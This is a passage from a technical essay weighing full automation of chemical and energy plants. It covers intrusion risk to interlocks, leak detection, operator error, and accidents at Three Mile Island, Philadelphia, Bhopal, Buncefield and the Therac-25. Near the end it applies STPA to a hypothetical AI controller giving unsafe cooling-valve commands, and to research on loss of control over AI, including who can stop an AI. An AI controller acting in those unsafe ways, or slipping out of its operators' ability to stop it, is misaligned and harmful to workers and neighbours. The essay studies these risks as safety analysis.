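With only the relief valve left, the vessel bursts once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often as from chance failures. The better interlock, which made up for the missing operator in the earlier calculation, makes no difference here. A hardwired relay brings the rate back to once in a million years, provided that cutting power to the valves is enough to stop the reaction. It would not be enough if the intruder had already loaded all the ingredients and could also stop the cooling pump.

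The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed rate of intrusions. Attacks would burst the vessel no more often than chance failures do only if intrusions of this kind happened less than once in 10,000 years. Control systems are only a few decades old, so nobody could demonstrate such a low rate from experience with them.

Putting the operator back would not necessarily help. Marszal counts an operator's response to an alarm as hackable, because the alarm appears on a computer the intruder controls. An operator with a mechanical thermometer on the vessel and a hand-operated water valve would be a real barrier, but the operator would need a reason to check the thermometer while the screen showed a steady 60 °C.

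Even 10⁻⁴ may be optimistic. The relief valve's one-in-a-hundred figure applies to the runaway reactions it was sized for, but an intruder can cause a worse one by loading everything at once, stopping the stirrer and then shutting off the cooling. If the gas forms faster than the valve can release it, the valve's PFD is close to 1 and the vessel bursts in nearly every such attack. At the assumed attack rate, that is about one burst a century. A feed orifice, or a vessel too small to hold a dangerous charge, would keep the intruder from causing such a reaction.

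### Costs, false trips and displaced risk

Cost is the most common objection to changing an existing process. In 2010, Bayer compared four other ways of making MIC. Each would have needed new equipment and further research, and the US Environmental Protection Agency would have had to approve the pesticides again, since a new process could leave different impurities in them. The products were near the end of their commercial life, so that could have cost more than the change was worth.

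Hendershot replies that inherently safer plants are often simpler and cheaper, and that the best opportunities come early in research and development. This helps a company designing a fully automated plant from scratch more than one automating an existing plant. Hardwired barriers are easier to add later, and Marszal calls the common ones inexpensive. But Lampe and Gold concede that engineered controls scale poorly because engineers usually design each one for a specific situation.

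A company may also reject a barrier whose benefit to society exceeds its cost. In an example from the National Research Council, an accident that would cost a company $50 million has a 3% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $1.5 million a year. A measure that halves the risk is profitable if it costs less than $750,000 a year. If the accident would also do $200 million of damage to neighbours, and the company would never have to pay for that damage, the same measure would be worth up to $3.75 million a year to everyone affected, but the company would still expect to save only $750,000 a year.

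Another objection is that extra barriers cause unwanted shutdowns, since a fault in either the programmable interlock or the relay can stop the reactor. These shutdowns reduce production and can be dangerous. The National Research Council notes that accidents are most likely during start-up and shutdown, and the fatal explosion at Institute in 2008 happened during a start-up.

Suppose the relay causes one false shutdown every 20 years, and one restart in 10,000 ends with a burst vessel. The relay then adds 5 × 10⁻⁶ burst vessels a year. At the assumed intrusion rate, it prevents nearly 10⁻⁴ a year, about twenty times as many. It would cause as many bursts as it prevents if intrusions happened only about once in 2,000 years. The relay is therefore worth having unless intrusions are much rarer than assumed or restarts are much more dangerous. Engineers can reduce false shutdowns with two-out-of-three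 voting.

Smaller stocks can have the same drawback, because production has to stop whenever the tank is full or empty. The National Research Council found no sign that Bayer had weighed this against the danger of a larger stock when it chose 18 tonnes, so nobody could say whether 14 or 27 tonnes would have been safer. A process like DuPont's avoids the problem when the unit that makes the chemical and the unit that uses it can run at the same rate. At Institute the units could not always match, because some of the pesticides were made in batches or for only part of the year.

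Critics also point out that a company can make its own site safer by moving the danger elsewhere. After Bayer stopped making two of its pesticides at Institute, the site kept using them to make other products but bought them from outside. This moved the hazard of making them to the supplier, and trucks or trains had to deliver them. A change at one site can also reduce danger elsewhere, as when DuPont began making MIC on the spot at La Porte and no longer needed deliveries from Institute. To tell whether a change reduces the total risk or only moves it, an assessor has to add up the risk at the plant, at its suppliers and on the way between them.

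The danger can also shift to another chemical on the same site. In 1978 Union Carbide switched one pesticide at Institute to a process that used MIC, because the old process was corrosive and produced more waste. At La Porte, DuPont used inherently safer design to almost eliminate its stock of MIC, but a release of more than 23,000 pounds of methyl mercaptan, another toxic chemical, later killed four workers there, according to ISHN's *CSB chief on DuPont LaPorte investigation*.

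The hardest objection is that relief valves cannot handle some hazards. At Bhopal, the gas escaped through the devices that protected the tank from excess pressure, and a laboratory that stores a dangerous virus has no pressure to relieve. Marszal's solution for the hydrogen reactor, an analogue copy of the interlock, works for any hazard that a simple measurement can detect and a single action can stop.

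Relays work less well where the safe response depends on many readings or a long sequence of steps, because complicated relay logic is hard to test and to modify correctly. Simple relays also cannot check themselves, whereas a programmable logic solver can detect and report many of its own faults. An unstaffed plant that relied on relays to keep hackers out would therefore need more frequent proof tests, and so more visits from workers.

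## Do people catch what automatic systems miss?

Supporters and critics of full automation disagree mainly about *c*, the share people catch of the accidents that get past the safeguards, and *b*, the number of accidents people cause. Investigators write up accidents, but a fault that someone corrects in time often leaves no report, so *c* is harder to measure than *b*.

### Who finds a gas leak

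The best counts come from oil and gas platforms in British waters, whose owners have given HSE detailed reports of leaks since October 1992, including how each leak was detected. Hilditch and McNay, in *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates*, analysed 2,619 gas releases up to the end of 2015:

| Size of release | Number | Detected by fixed gas detectors | Not detected by them |
|---|---|---|---|
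| Major | 152 | 97 (64%) | 55 |
| Significant | 1,409 | 770 (55%) | 639 |
| Minor | 1,058 | 482 (46%) | 576 |
| All | 2,619 | 1,349 (52%) | 1,270 |

HSE's own figures are a little higher. *Fire and Gas Detection* gives about 60%, based on eight years of releases, and *Acoustic leak detection* gives 65% for conventional gas detectors.

Hilditch and McNay found little support for the common industry explanation that the detection rate is low because the records include many leaks too small for the detectors to target. Leaving out minor leaks raises the rate only to 55.5%. Detector position may matter more. Detectors about 5 metres apart found 62 of 64 simulated leaks on a platform module. Hilditch and McNay then examined 27 real layouts from 18 facilities. Fewer than half followed the method behind that spacing, and fewer than half of those achieved the usual coverage.

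Workers found many of the leaks that the detectors missed. Offshore's *Report investigates trend in increasing hydrocarbon releases* (2009) summarises a study by HSE's laboratory of major and significant releases between 2001 and 2007. Workers noticed such leaks most often by sight, closely followed by sound and smell.

This is good evidence that people catch things sensors miss, but it overstates what a platform would lose without a resident crew. Many leaks start with someone working on the equipment, as the Norwegian records showed. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) identifies crews' failure to cut equipment off properly from the live process as one of the main causes of British offshore releases. A technician who opens the wrong flange will probably notice the gas, whether or not the platform has a resident crew.

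Only a resident crew would find leaks that fixed detectors miss and that begin when nobody is working on the equipment. If 60 of every 100 leaks begin during manual work, as in Norway, and detectors miss 48, as in Britain, there could be anywhere from 0 to 40 such leaks, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The published totals don't show the overlap, and they leave out any leak that nobody found.

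Better sensors could detect some of the leaks that automatic systems miss. A conventional gas detector works only if enough gas reaches it, and on an open deck the wind may carry the gas away first. An acoustic detector picks up the ultrasonic noise of the leak, so ventilation does not affect it, and one device can cover a radius of up to 10 metres. However, it needs a source pressure above roughly 2 bar and cannot sense gas that has already collected in a room. HSE therefore recommends using acoustic detectors in addition to conventional ones, not instead of them. It also warns that an undetected leak may continue for some time on a normally unattended platform.

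A company would need to know how well its whole detector network works before relying on it alone. HSE's *Fixed flammable gas detector systems on offshore installations* says this is currently difficult to assess.

### Accidents without a warning

People can limit the damage by finding a leak, but they can prevent the leak by catching the fault first. In *Importance of indications of deviations for preventing incidents at Seveso sites*, Manuel, Spruijt and colleagues (2025) examined how often people missed that opportunity, using Dutch records of 375 incidents from 2004 to 2023 at sites that European law regulates because of the hazardous materials they hold. In each incident, the process had deviated from its intended state and nobody had corrected it.

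Recovery takes four steps. Something must indicate the deviation, such as a warning light; someone must notice it, understand it, and respond in time. For each incident, the analysts recorded the first step that failed:

| First step to fail | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No adequate indication | 52% |
| Nobody noticed the indication | 16% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 12% |
| Wrong or late response | 11% |
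| Unknown | 9% |

In about half of these incidents, neither a more attentive operator nor an AI reading the same instruments would have helped, because there was no adequate warning sign to notice. Most often, the company had never provided a suitable gauge, inspection or test. In one case, grit wore through equipment carrying nitric acid. The company knew erosion was a risk and regularly removed parts of the installation, but never inspected them for erosion.

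In at least 39% of the incidents, people had a usable warning but failed to act on it correctly. At one plant, a pressure gauge between a bursting disc and a safety valve read exactly 0 millibar for nine weeks. The reading normally fluctuated, so a constant zero meant the space was no longer airtight. The operators used the gauge only to tell whether the disc had burst, and when it burst, vinyl chloride escaped through the loose safety valve. A simple program could have flagged the constant reading, if someone had thought to write one.

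Elsewhere, an operator on an evening round found a corroded flange leaking hydrogen chloride. The day shift decided to clamp it until the next shutdown, but because of a communication error, nobody applied the plastic wrapping and nitrogen meant to stop the corrosion, and the leak became much worse. A robot could have found the flange just as well, but the repair would still have gone wrong.

These figures are not enough to calculate *c*, because the database contains only failed recoveries. The 375 incidents would be a very good record if operators had caught 10,000 other deviations over the same 20 years, but a poor one if they had caught 100. The analysts also stopped at the first failure, so the table probably understates problems in the later steps.

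*Recovery uncovered* (2004), a thesis from Eindhoven University of Technology, describes how workers in the chemical industry catch and correct problems. It drew on five studies that used event reports, interviews, diaries and written scenarios. Detection always came first, but workers sometimes took countermeasures before they could explain the problem, or without ever explaining it. Early detection, teamwork, communication and detailed knowledge of the process all helped. A lone supervisor responsible for several plants would have less teamwork and communication to rely on, and less detailed knowledge of each process.

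### How often operators get an alarm wrong

The reactor calculation assumed that an operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. Risk analysts often use that figure, but they rarely have measurements from the plant they are studying to support it.

The chance of failure depends heavily on the time available. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how often a control-room team will fail to diagnose an abnormal event. Failure is practically certain if the team has only one minute, but the estimated chance falls to one in ten at ten minutes and one in a thousand at thirty. These estimates are for nuclear control rooms and rest largely on expert judgement. By these estimates, a one-in-ten chance of failure is reasonable for an operator who has ten minutes to work out why the reactor is heating up, but far too optimistic for one who has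 two minutes.

The number of alarms matters too. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes tests on refinery operators and pipeline controllers at rates of 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. The researchers started at 15 because an earlier study had found no effect at rates below ten.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 volunteers on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were chemical engineering students, and the average age was 25. The researchers split them into four groups with different kinds of support and gave everyone three faults to handle. In the hardest, the reactor's heat-recovery system lost its cooling control and alarms flooded the screen. The researchers counted it as an error if the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm.

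In that scenario, the group whose alarms the system had sorted by priority made fewer errors than the group with unsorted alarms (p = 0.034, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). Sorting made no measurable difference to errors in the two easier scenarios. With about 30 comparisons between those groups, one or two would look significant by chance, so the error result is only suggestive. It does fit the other differences in the hardest scenario, where the group with sorted alarms also kept the reactor under control for longer. Students' error rates on a simulator would be a poor guide to those of an experienced crew, but the comparison suggests that *c* depends on the control room as well as on the operator.

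Better data may already exist in control system logs. Amazu and colleagues point out that plants usually leave recovery from alarms to people because the possible causes vary so much, and that control systems record what the operators do. Companies rarely analyse these records. A company planning to remove its operators could go through several years of them and count the interventions that prevented a shutdown or a more serious event, and those that made matters worse. The counts would let it estimate *c* and *b* for its own plant, at least for actions taken through the control system.

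### Three Mile Island and Philadelphia

Two emergencies show how much depends on what operators know and what they are able to do.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure, but it stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. The valve's light on the control panel showed only whether the control system had signalled the valve to close. The light went out as usual, so the operators believed the valve was shut.

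About two minutes after the pumps stopped, the emergency cooling started automatically. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit, and feared that the circuit was overfilling, a danger their training had stressed. But steam forming elsewhere was pushing the water up. Less than three minutes after the emergency cooling began, they switched off one of its pumps and throttled the flow from the other. More than 100 alarms sounded in the early minutes. The relief valve kept leaking for over two hours, until a shift supervisor who had just arrived suspected it and the crew closed a backup valve. By then the reactor had suffered severe damage, and about half its core eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the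 emergency cooling on during the early stages.

People also caught faults that night. Two closed valves were blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators, and an operator found and opened them after eight minutes. The supervisor who suspected that the relief valve was open had not spent the previous two hours believing it was shut. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced a similar stuck valve and had also cut back the emergency cooling, but they recognised the leak after about 20 minutes. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, which made the mistake much less dangerous.

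Forty years after Three Mile Island, operators at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery made the right decision within minutes. The refinery used hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic and can form a drifting cloud, to make an ingredient of petrol. CSB's *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022) gives the timing for 21 June 2019:

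| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00:16 | A corroded pipe elbow bursts, releasing a cloud of about 95% propane and 2.5% hydrofluoric acid |
| 4:02:06 | The cloud ignites, and the control system loses contact with the pumps for the water cannons |
| 4:02:15 | Backup power in the unit fails |
| 4:02:37 | The control-room operator starts the transfer of acid to a separate drum |
| 4:12 | The operator tries to start the water pumps remotely, without success |
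| 4:22 | A vessel explodes, throwing a 17-tonne fragment across the river |
| 4:39 | A supervisor in firefighting gear starts a water pump by hand |

The transfer began two minutes and 21 seconds after the leak, just within the company's target of two and a half minutes, and moved about 339,000 pounds (154 tonnes) of acid out of the unit. The system was designed to finish in seven or eight minutes, which would have been more than ten minutes before the largest explosion. The refinery estimated that 5,239 pounds of acid escaped from the equipment and that water spray captured 1,968 pounds of it. Five workers and a firefighter had minor injuries, and CSB knew of no off-site harm from the acid.

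The control-room operator did not work out what was happening from the screens. The first alarms were for low flow and pump vibration, and the operator told a colleague outside, "I think I lost flow on P-14", a pump. The colleague had heard a bang, opened a door and seen a cloud, but the radio garbled the reply. After the fire started, the control room's camera feeds went black. Another field operator then radioed the control room to transfer the acid and shut everything down.

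An automatic trigger could probably have started the transfer sooner. Acid detectors had already sounded in the control room, and an interlock that tripped when two of three detectors registered acid could have acted before the cloud ignited. The refinery had chosen manual activation. A false trigger would interrupt production but would not release any acid if the drum and valves worked as intended.

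Software would have had more trouble starting the water cannons because the fire had cut its link to the pumps. One operator tried to reach them on foot but had to turn back because of the heat, and the supervisor succeeded nearly 40 minutes after the leak began. Workers also closed valves by hand to stop hydrocarbons and steam entering the unit. Refineries can rely less on such improvisation by protecting control cables and power supplies from fire and installing emergency valves that operators can close from a distance, as CSB recommended.

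Nobody caught the original fault, a pipe elbow in place since about 1973 whose wall had thinned from 8.2 millimetres to less than 0.3. The refinery measured pipe thickness at selected points, and industry guidance did not require it to check every component. The neighbouring pipes were still thick enough, because their steel contained less nickel and copper and corroded more slowly. The industry has since begun to require checks of every component in the most corrosion-prone parts of such units.

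The two crews had different powers as well as different information. Operators at Three Mile Island could reduce a protection that was already working, while those at Philadelphia could add one, and the worst result of a mistaken transfer would have been an unnecessary shutdown. Companies could keep operators' power to add protections and restrict their power to reduce them, for example by letting anyone trigger a safe shutdown but requiring independent confirmation to stop emergency cooling. This would suit a reactor with a known safe state better than one like Dalton's, where no available action would have stopped the reaction.

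### Supervising a machine that is usually right

Operators at Three Mile Island faced an unusual emergency. Supervisors of highly automated plants have a further difficulty because the automation works correctly nearly all the time.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested the effect in 1993 on volunteers using a flight simulator. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to step in when it missed one. They caught about four in five of its failures when its reliability varied during the session, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges did well in both conditions. But the sessions were short, and a control-room shift lasts for hours, far longer than the half hour for which Bainbridge says people can keep watch effectively.

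Skills also fade unevenly. In 2014, Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had held up fairly well, even though they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising instrument failures. The findings partly contradict Bainbridge, who expected manual control to deteriorate as well. They are not very reassuring for a chemical plant, where working out which valve to turn in an emergency, and why, is usually harder than turning it.

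Even an alert and skilled supervisor can make a good system worse. A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. The result undermines the assumption that adding a person can only help, but it doesn't show that an operator would make a chemical plant more dangerous, since most of the experiments involved tasks such as classifying images or making forecasts. Work on control rooms has also raised the concern that, when automation is reliable, further intervention may add only delays and errors.

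A supervisor can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose a controller makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. If a supervisor corrects 80 of those errors but also mistakenly overrides 1% of the good decisions, they introduce 999 new errors. In this example, supervision would reduce errors only if the supervisor overrode fewer than about one good decision in 1,250.

The Yokkaichi operators who asked whether they could stop the AI were considering this kind of override. Stopping it would have done the plant little harm, because they could have gone back to conventional control.

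However, the consequences of errors matter as well as their number. If 999 mistaken overrides each cause a safe shutdown and the 80 corrections include one that prevents a toxic release, the supervisor may still be worth having. But the supervisor could do more harm than good if even one mistaken override disables the emergency cooling.

### Which human checks to keep

The case for keeping someone only to watch the screens is weak. Much of that work is comparing readings with limits and noticing trends, which software can do continuously. When the readings contain no warning, as in about half of the Dutch incidents, a person cannot detect the problem from the screen either. A person could help when there is an unusual combination of readings that nobody has programmed a response to. But the people who recognise those combinations are likely to be the ones who run the plant regularly and know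 the process well, so a less practised supervisor would keep only a little of that benefit.

There is better evidence for having people walk the plant. Workers saw, heard or smelled many of the offshore leaks that fixed detectors missed, and field operators at Philadelphia understood the emergency before control room staff did. Much of this work is sensing, though, so machines could do a large part of it. A robot with a camera, a microphone and a gas sensor could inspect the same equipment every hour, including in places too dangerous for people. HSE found hand-held ultrasonic detectors very effective for small leaks at flanges and fittings, and a robot could carry one. The robot would still need to recognise abnormal sights and noises, and the company would have to test it on leaks it had not encountered before, in wind, rain and background noise.

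Inspection and maintenance are harder to do without. The elbow at Philadelphia and the eroded equipment in the Netherlands needed a measurement in the right place, and supervision could not have replaced it. Robots and permanently installed sensors could take many more measurements than technicians do. Repairs are harder to automate because they vary so much and because damage to a plant may extend to the equipment meant to help. In the hardest scenario of Amazu and colleagues' experiment, the control-room operator could do no more than keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while an imagined field operator fixed the cooling.

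Someone also has to decide whether a change is safe. At one Dutch site, rising production had gradually increased the flow of oleum, a form of concentrated sulphuric acid, through a carbon-steel pipe. The faster flow wore away the steel's protective layer. The pipe leaked 250 kilograms of oleum, and nearly 1,700 workers had to shelter from the acid mist. Nobody had treated the higher flow as a change that needed approval, and the company had not connected it with an earlier, similar leak. Software could flag a flow higher than the pipe was originally designed for, and an AI might suggest why that is dangerous. Engineers would still have to decide what the design allows, but they can do that from an office, before the plant runs.

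## Do independent safeguards hold when software or upkeep fails?

The reactor calculation assumed that the alarm, the interlock and the relief valve fail independently. Engineers judge independence mainly from the design, by checking whether two safeguards share a sensor, a valve or a power supply. The accidents at Bhopal and Buncefield, and a series of overdoses from a hospital radiation machine, show that this check can miss faults in software or upkeep.

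### Four idle safeguards at Bhopal

Late on 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC) at the Bhopal pesticide plant. FABIG's *Union Carbide India Ltd (UCIL), Bhopal, India, 02 December 1984* suggests that a faulty valve let in about a tonne of water meant for cleaning pipes. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* leaves open whether the cause was sabotage or a mistake in isolating the tank. The water reacted with the MIC and gave off heat.

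HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* records that an operator noticed at 11 p.m. that the pressure in a tank had risen but was still within its working range. By 12.15 a.m. the pressure was rising fast. The operator went to the tank and heard rumbling inside it and a screech from the safety valve. About 40 tonnes of toxic vapour escaped through the relief system and drifted over nearby houses.

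The plant had equipment that should have slowed the reaction or dealt with the gas:

| Safeguard | Purpose | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC at about 0 °C, so that any reaction would be slow | Off since June; coolant drained for use elsewhere in the plant |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas | Turned off three weeks earlier |
| Flare | Burn escaping gas | Out of service for maintenance |
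| Water curtain | Absorb gas in the open air | Unavailable |
| Relief valve | Keep the tank from bursting | Worked, and released the gas |

The National Research Council notes that the scrubber's liquid was warm the next morning, so the scrubber may have neutralised some of the gas. *The Crime of Union Carbide*, a page on a campaign website, quotes the company's report, which gave the MIC's temperature before the accident as 15–20 °C. By the rule of thumb that heat output doubles with every 10 °C rise, a reaction starts three to four times as fast at that temperature as at 0 °C.

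Death toll estimates differ by a factor of ten. IChemE gives an official toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates above 16,000, and explains that nobody knew how many people lived in the shanty town beside the plant. FABIG gives 3,787. Amnesty International attributes more than 22,000 deaths directly to the gas, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The World's Deadliest Industrial Disaster Exposed 500,000 People to Toxic Gas*.

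The four idle safeguards worked in very different ways, by cooling, chemical neutralisation, burning and spraying, so a broken sensor or a programming error was unlikely to disable them all. But all four depended on the same company, which kept MIC in the tank while they were out of service.

Suppose each of a plant's four safeguards is out of service 10% of the time. If the outages are unrelated, all four are out together for less than an hour a year. Now suppose the company running a second plant maintains it well in 19 years out of 20, when each safeguard is out 6% of the time, and neglects it in the other year, when each is out 90% of the time. Each safeguard is still out about 10% of the time on average, but all four are out together for an average of 12 days a year, nearly all of them in the year of neglect. An analyst who checked each device's record separately would see no difference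 between the two plants.

### A missing padlock at Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to a six-million-litre tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. *Buncefield*, by Britain's regulators of major-hazard sites (the COMAH Competent Authority), describes what followed.

The control room display and three alarms all relied on one gauge that measured the level in the tank. At 3.05 a.m. the gauge stuck, so the displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling, and none of the three alarms could sound. A separate high-level switch should then have sounded its own alarm and closed the pipeline valves automatically, but it did neither. At 5.37 a.m. petrol began to spill from the roof of the tank.

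A cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by saw it and alerted the staff. At 6.01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. It happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet. The fire lasted five days.

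The switch had failed because its test lever had no padlock to hold it in place. Technicians tested the switch by raising the lever, which simulated a full tank. Afterwards the lever had to stay horizontal, and if it dropped below that position the switch stopped working. The manufacturer never made the padlock's purpose clear to Motherwell Control Systems, the company that installed the switch. Motherwell's staff, who seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, left it off.

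The switch could therefore pass a test and no longer work a minute later. The proof-test formula assumes that a device works immediately after a test, so it could have given a failure probability below 1% for a switch that was almost certain to fail. More frequent testing would not have helped, because each test was another chance to leave the lever down.

On paper the gauge and the switch were independent, because they detected the level in different ways and the switch acted without an operator. However, Motherwell both installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers supervised both devices. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and Motherwell came out several times but never established why. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the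 Buncefield Incident*, identifies this failure to pass on defects as one of the breakdowns that left the site unprotected. One supervisor did ask for a backup switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable.

Software could have detected that a tank was filling while its level reading stayed the same for two and a half hours. The Competent Authority reports that later versions of the gauging system had an alarm for this. But an automatic controller would have needed the flow rate, which the depot's supervisors did not receive for the pipeline filling the tank. It might also have relied on the emergency stop shown on the control-room screen, which nobody had ever connected to the valves.

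### One software fault in two machines

The history of the Therac-25, a hospital machine for treating cancer, is the closest thing to an experiment on replacing an independent safeguard with software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed that history from lawsuits and government files.

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Making X-rays took a beam current about 100 times as strong, and a turntable had to move a metal target and a filter into the beam's path. The strong beam would severely burn a patient if the filter was not in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left much of this protection to software in the Therac-25.

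Six patients received massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical treatment is about 200 rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation, but three of the patients received an estimated 13,000 to 25,000 rads.

In March 1986 the operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor back and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the program missed any correction made in that time. The operator was experienced and typed fast enough to make hers within those eight seconds. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescription, so she pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. Three weeks later the same fault injured a second patient at the hospital. Both men died of their injuries. Engineers at AECL, the manufacturer,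 could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist told them how quickly they had to type.

The Therac-20's program contained the same error that killed two people in Texas, but at the University of Chicago the machine's protective circuits made it only a nuisance. A physicist there noticed that fuses and breakers tripped, up to three times a week, whenever a new class of students began practising on the machine. He eventually found that certain ways of correcting an entry set off the fault, and that the circuits then kept the beam from turning on.

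This is strong evidence for a barrier that does not rely on software, but the Therac-20 also shows that a good barrier can hide a fault. The fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine, and nobody traced the cause until after the deaths in Texas. A company that removes an interlock without investigating why it tripped each time does not know what the interlock has been preventing.

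AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the company modified a switch and announced that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, although it had not established what caused the accident. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, relied on this claimed improvement when they ruled out the machine as the cause of a patient's burns.

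The eventual repairs included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong. Leveson and Turner say it protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, including undiscovered ones.

### Errors in the specification

Leveson and Turner found that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as leaving out a situation the software needs to handle. The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors.

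HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reached a similar result for industrial control systems. It examined 34 incidents and traced each to the stage at which the main error arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the breakdown:

| Stage | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
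| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Nearly two-thirds of the 34 incidents HSE analysed began with an error made before the system went into operation. The sample is so small that, even if HSE had drawn it at random, the true share that began with specification errors could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. The incidents are also old, since the analysis is unchanged from a 1995 edition, though HSE judged in 2003 that the findings still held. In *Design and implementation of safety systems*, Hodgins (2024) sees progress on such errors since then but thinks much remains to be done.

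A wrong specification can defeat even diverse safeguards. If it gives the reactor's limit as 180 °C instead of 80 °C, the programmer and the technician who adjusts the hardwired relay will both use the wrong figure.

The share for changes after commissioning matters more for an AI controller that engineers often retrain, because each retrained version is such a change, even if the program's code stays the same.

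### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known theoretical argument against relying on more safeguards. He was concerned with plants where parts can affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot see, and where events follow one another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. Perrow expected such plants to have a serious accident eventually, however well people ran them. He thought that adding safeguards could make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. For example, going from six safeguards to seven raises the number of pairs that can interact from 15 to 21.

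The firewater pump at Buncefield is a good example because it was a safeguard that probably started a fire. Bhopal supports Perrow's theory less well, as he later acknowledged, because the company had left its safeguards switched off, which was enough to cause the accident without any subtle interaction. Perrow placed chemical plants among the technologies that society should tolerate and improve rather than give up. His theory is also hard to apply to a particular design. Engineers have no agreed measure of complexity, so they cannot use the theory to calculate whether a seventh safeguard would prevent more accidents than it caused.

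Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, raises the more specific objection that an accident can happen when every component does what its designers intended. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) retells a case, described earlier by Kletz, in which a computer controlled a batch reactor. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the valves as they were. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, just after it had added catalyst to the reactor and begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and held the water at the low rate, as instructed. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents through the relief valve.

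The computer, the oil sensor and the relief valve all worked. A layer of protection analysis would have included a failure rate for this event only if someone had already thought of it.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes that software is safe or unsafe only in relation to the equipment it controls. She also distrusts failure probabilities for software. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, somebody had used a probability estimate to persuade managers that the accident could not happen. She contrasts this with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that inspectors can verify. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years, and in the following 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. Submarines have crews and very strict maintenance, though, so this record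 is weak evidence about plants that have neither.

Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for dangerous commands instead of broken parts. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the plant could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, what commands it can give and what information it gets back. For every command, they ask how it could be dangerous. STPA distinguishes four ways, shown here for the command that opens the reactor's cooling-water valve:

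| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The AI leaves the valve shut to save water while the reaction is heating up |
| The controller gives it when it should not | The AI cools the vessel so much that the ingredients stop reacting and build up |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI adds the feed first and the water afterwards |
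| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The AI closes the valve once the temperature falls, although unreacted material remains |

Finally, the analysts look for reasons a controller might act this way. In the second row, every reading could be correct and the temperature could seem safely low. The danger comes later, when the mixture warms up and the accumulated material reacts all at once. Designers could prevent this by stopping the feed when the temperature is too low as well as too high, a rule that a study of equipment failures might never suggest.

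STPA also applies to the people and systems that supervise an AI. In December 2025 researchers used it to study loss of control over AI. For an automated plant, analysts would ask how the company learns what its AI is doing, who can stop it, and how an order to stop could come too late.

STPA lists dangerous situations but does not estimate how often each will arise. A company that finds 200 of them and has money to fix only 20 must rank them, and it would probably rely on the estimates that Leveson distrusts.

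### The engineers' reply

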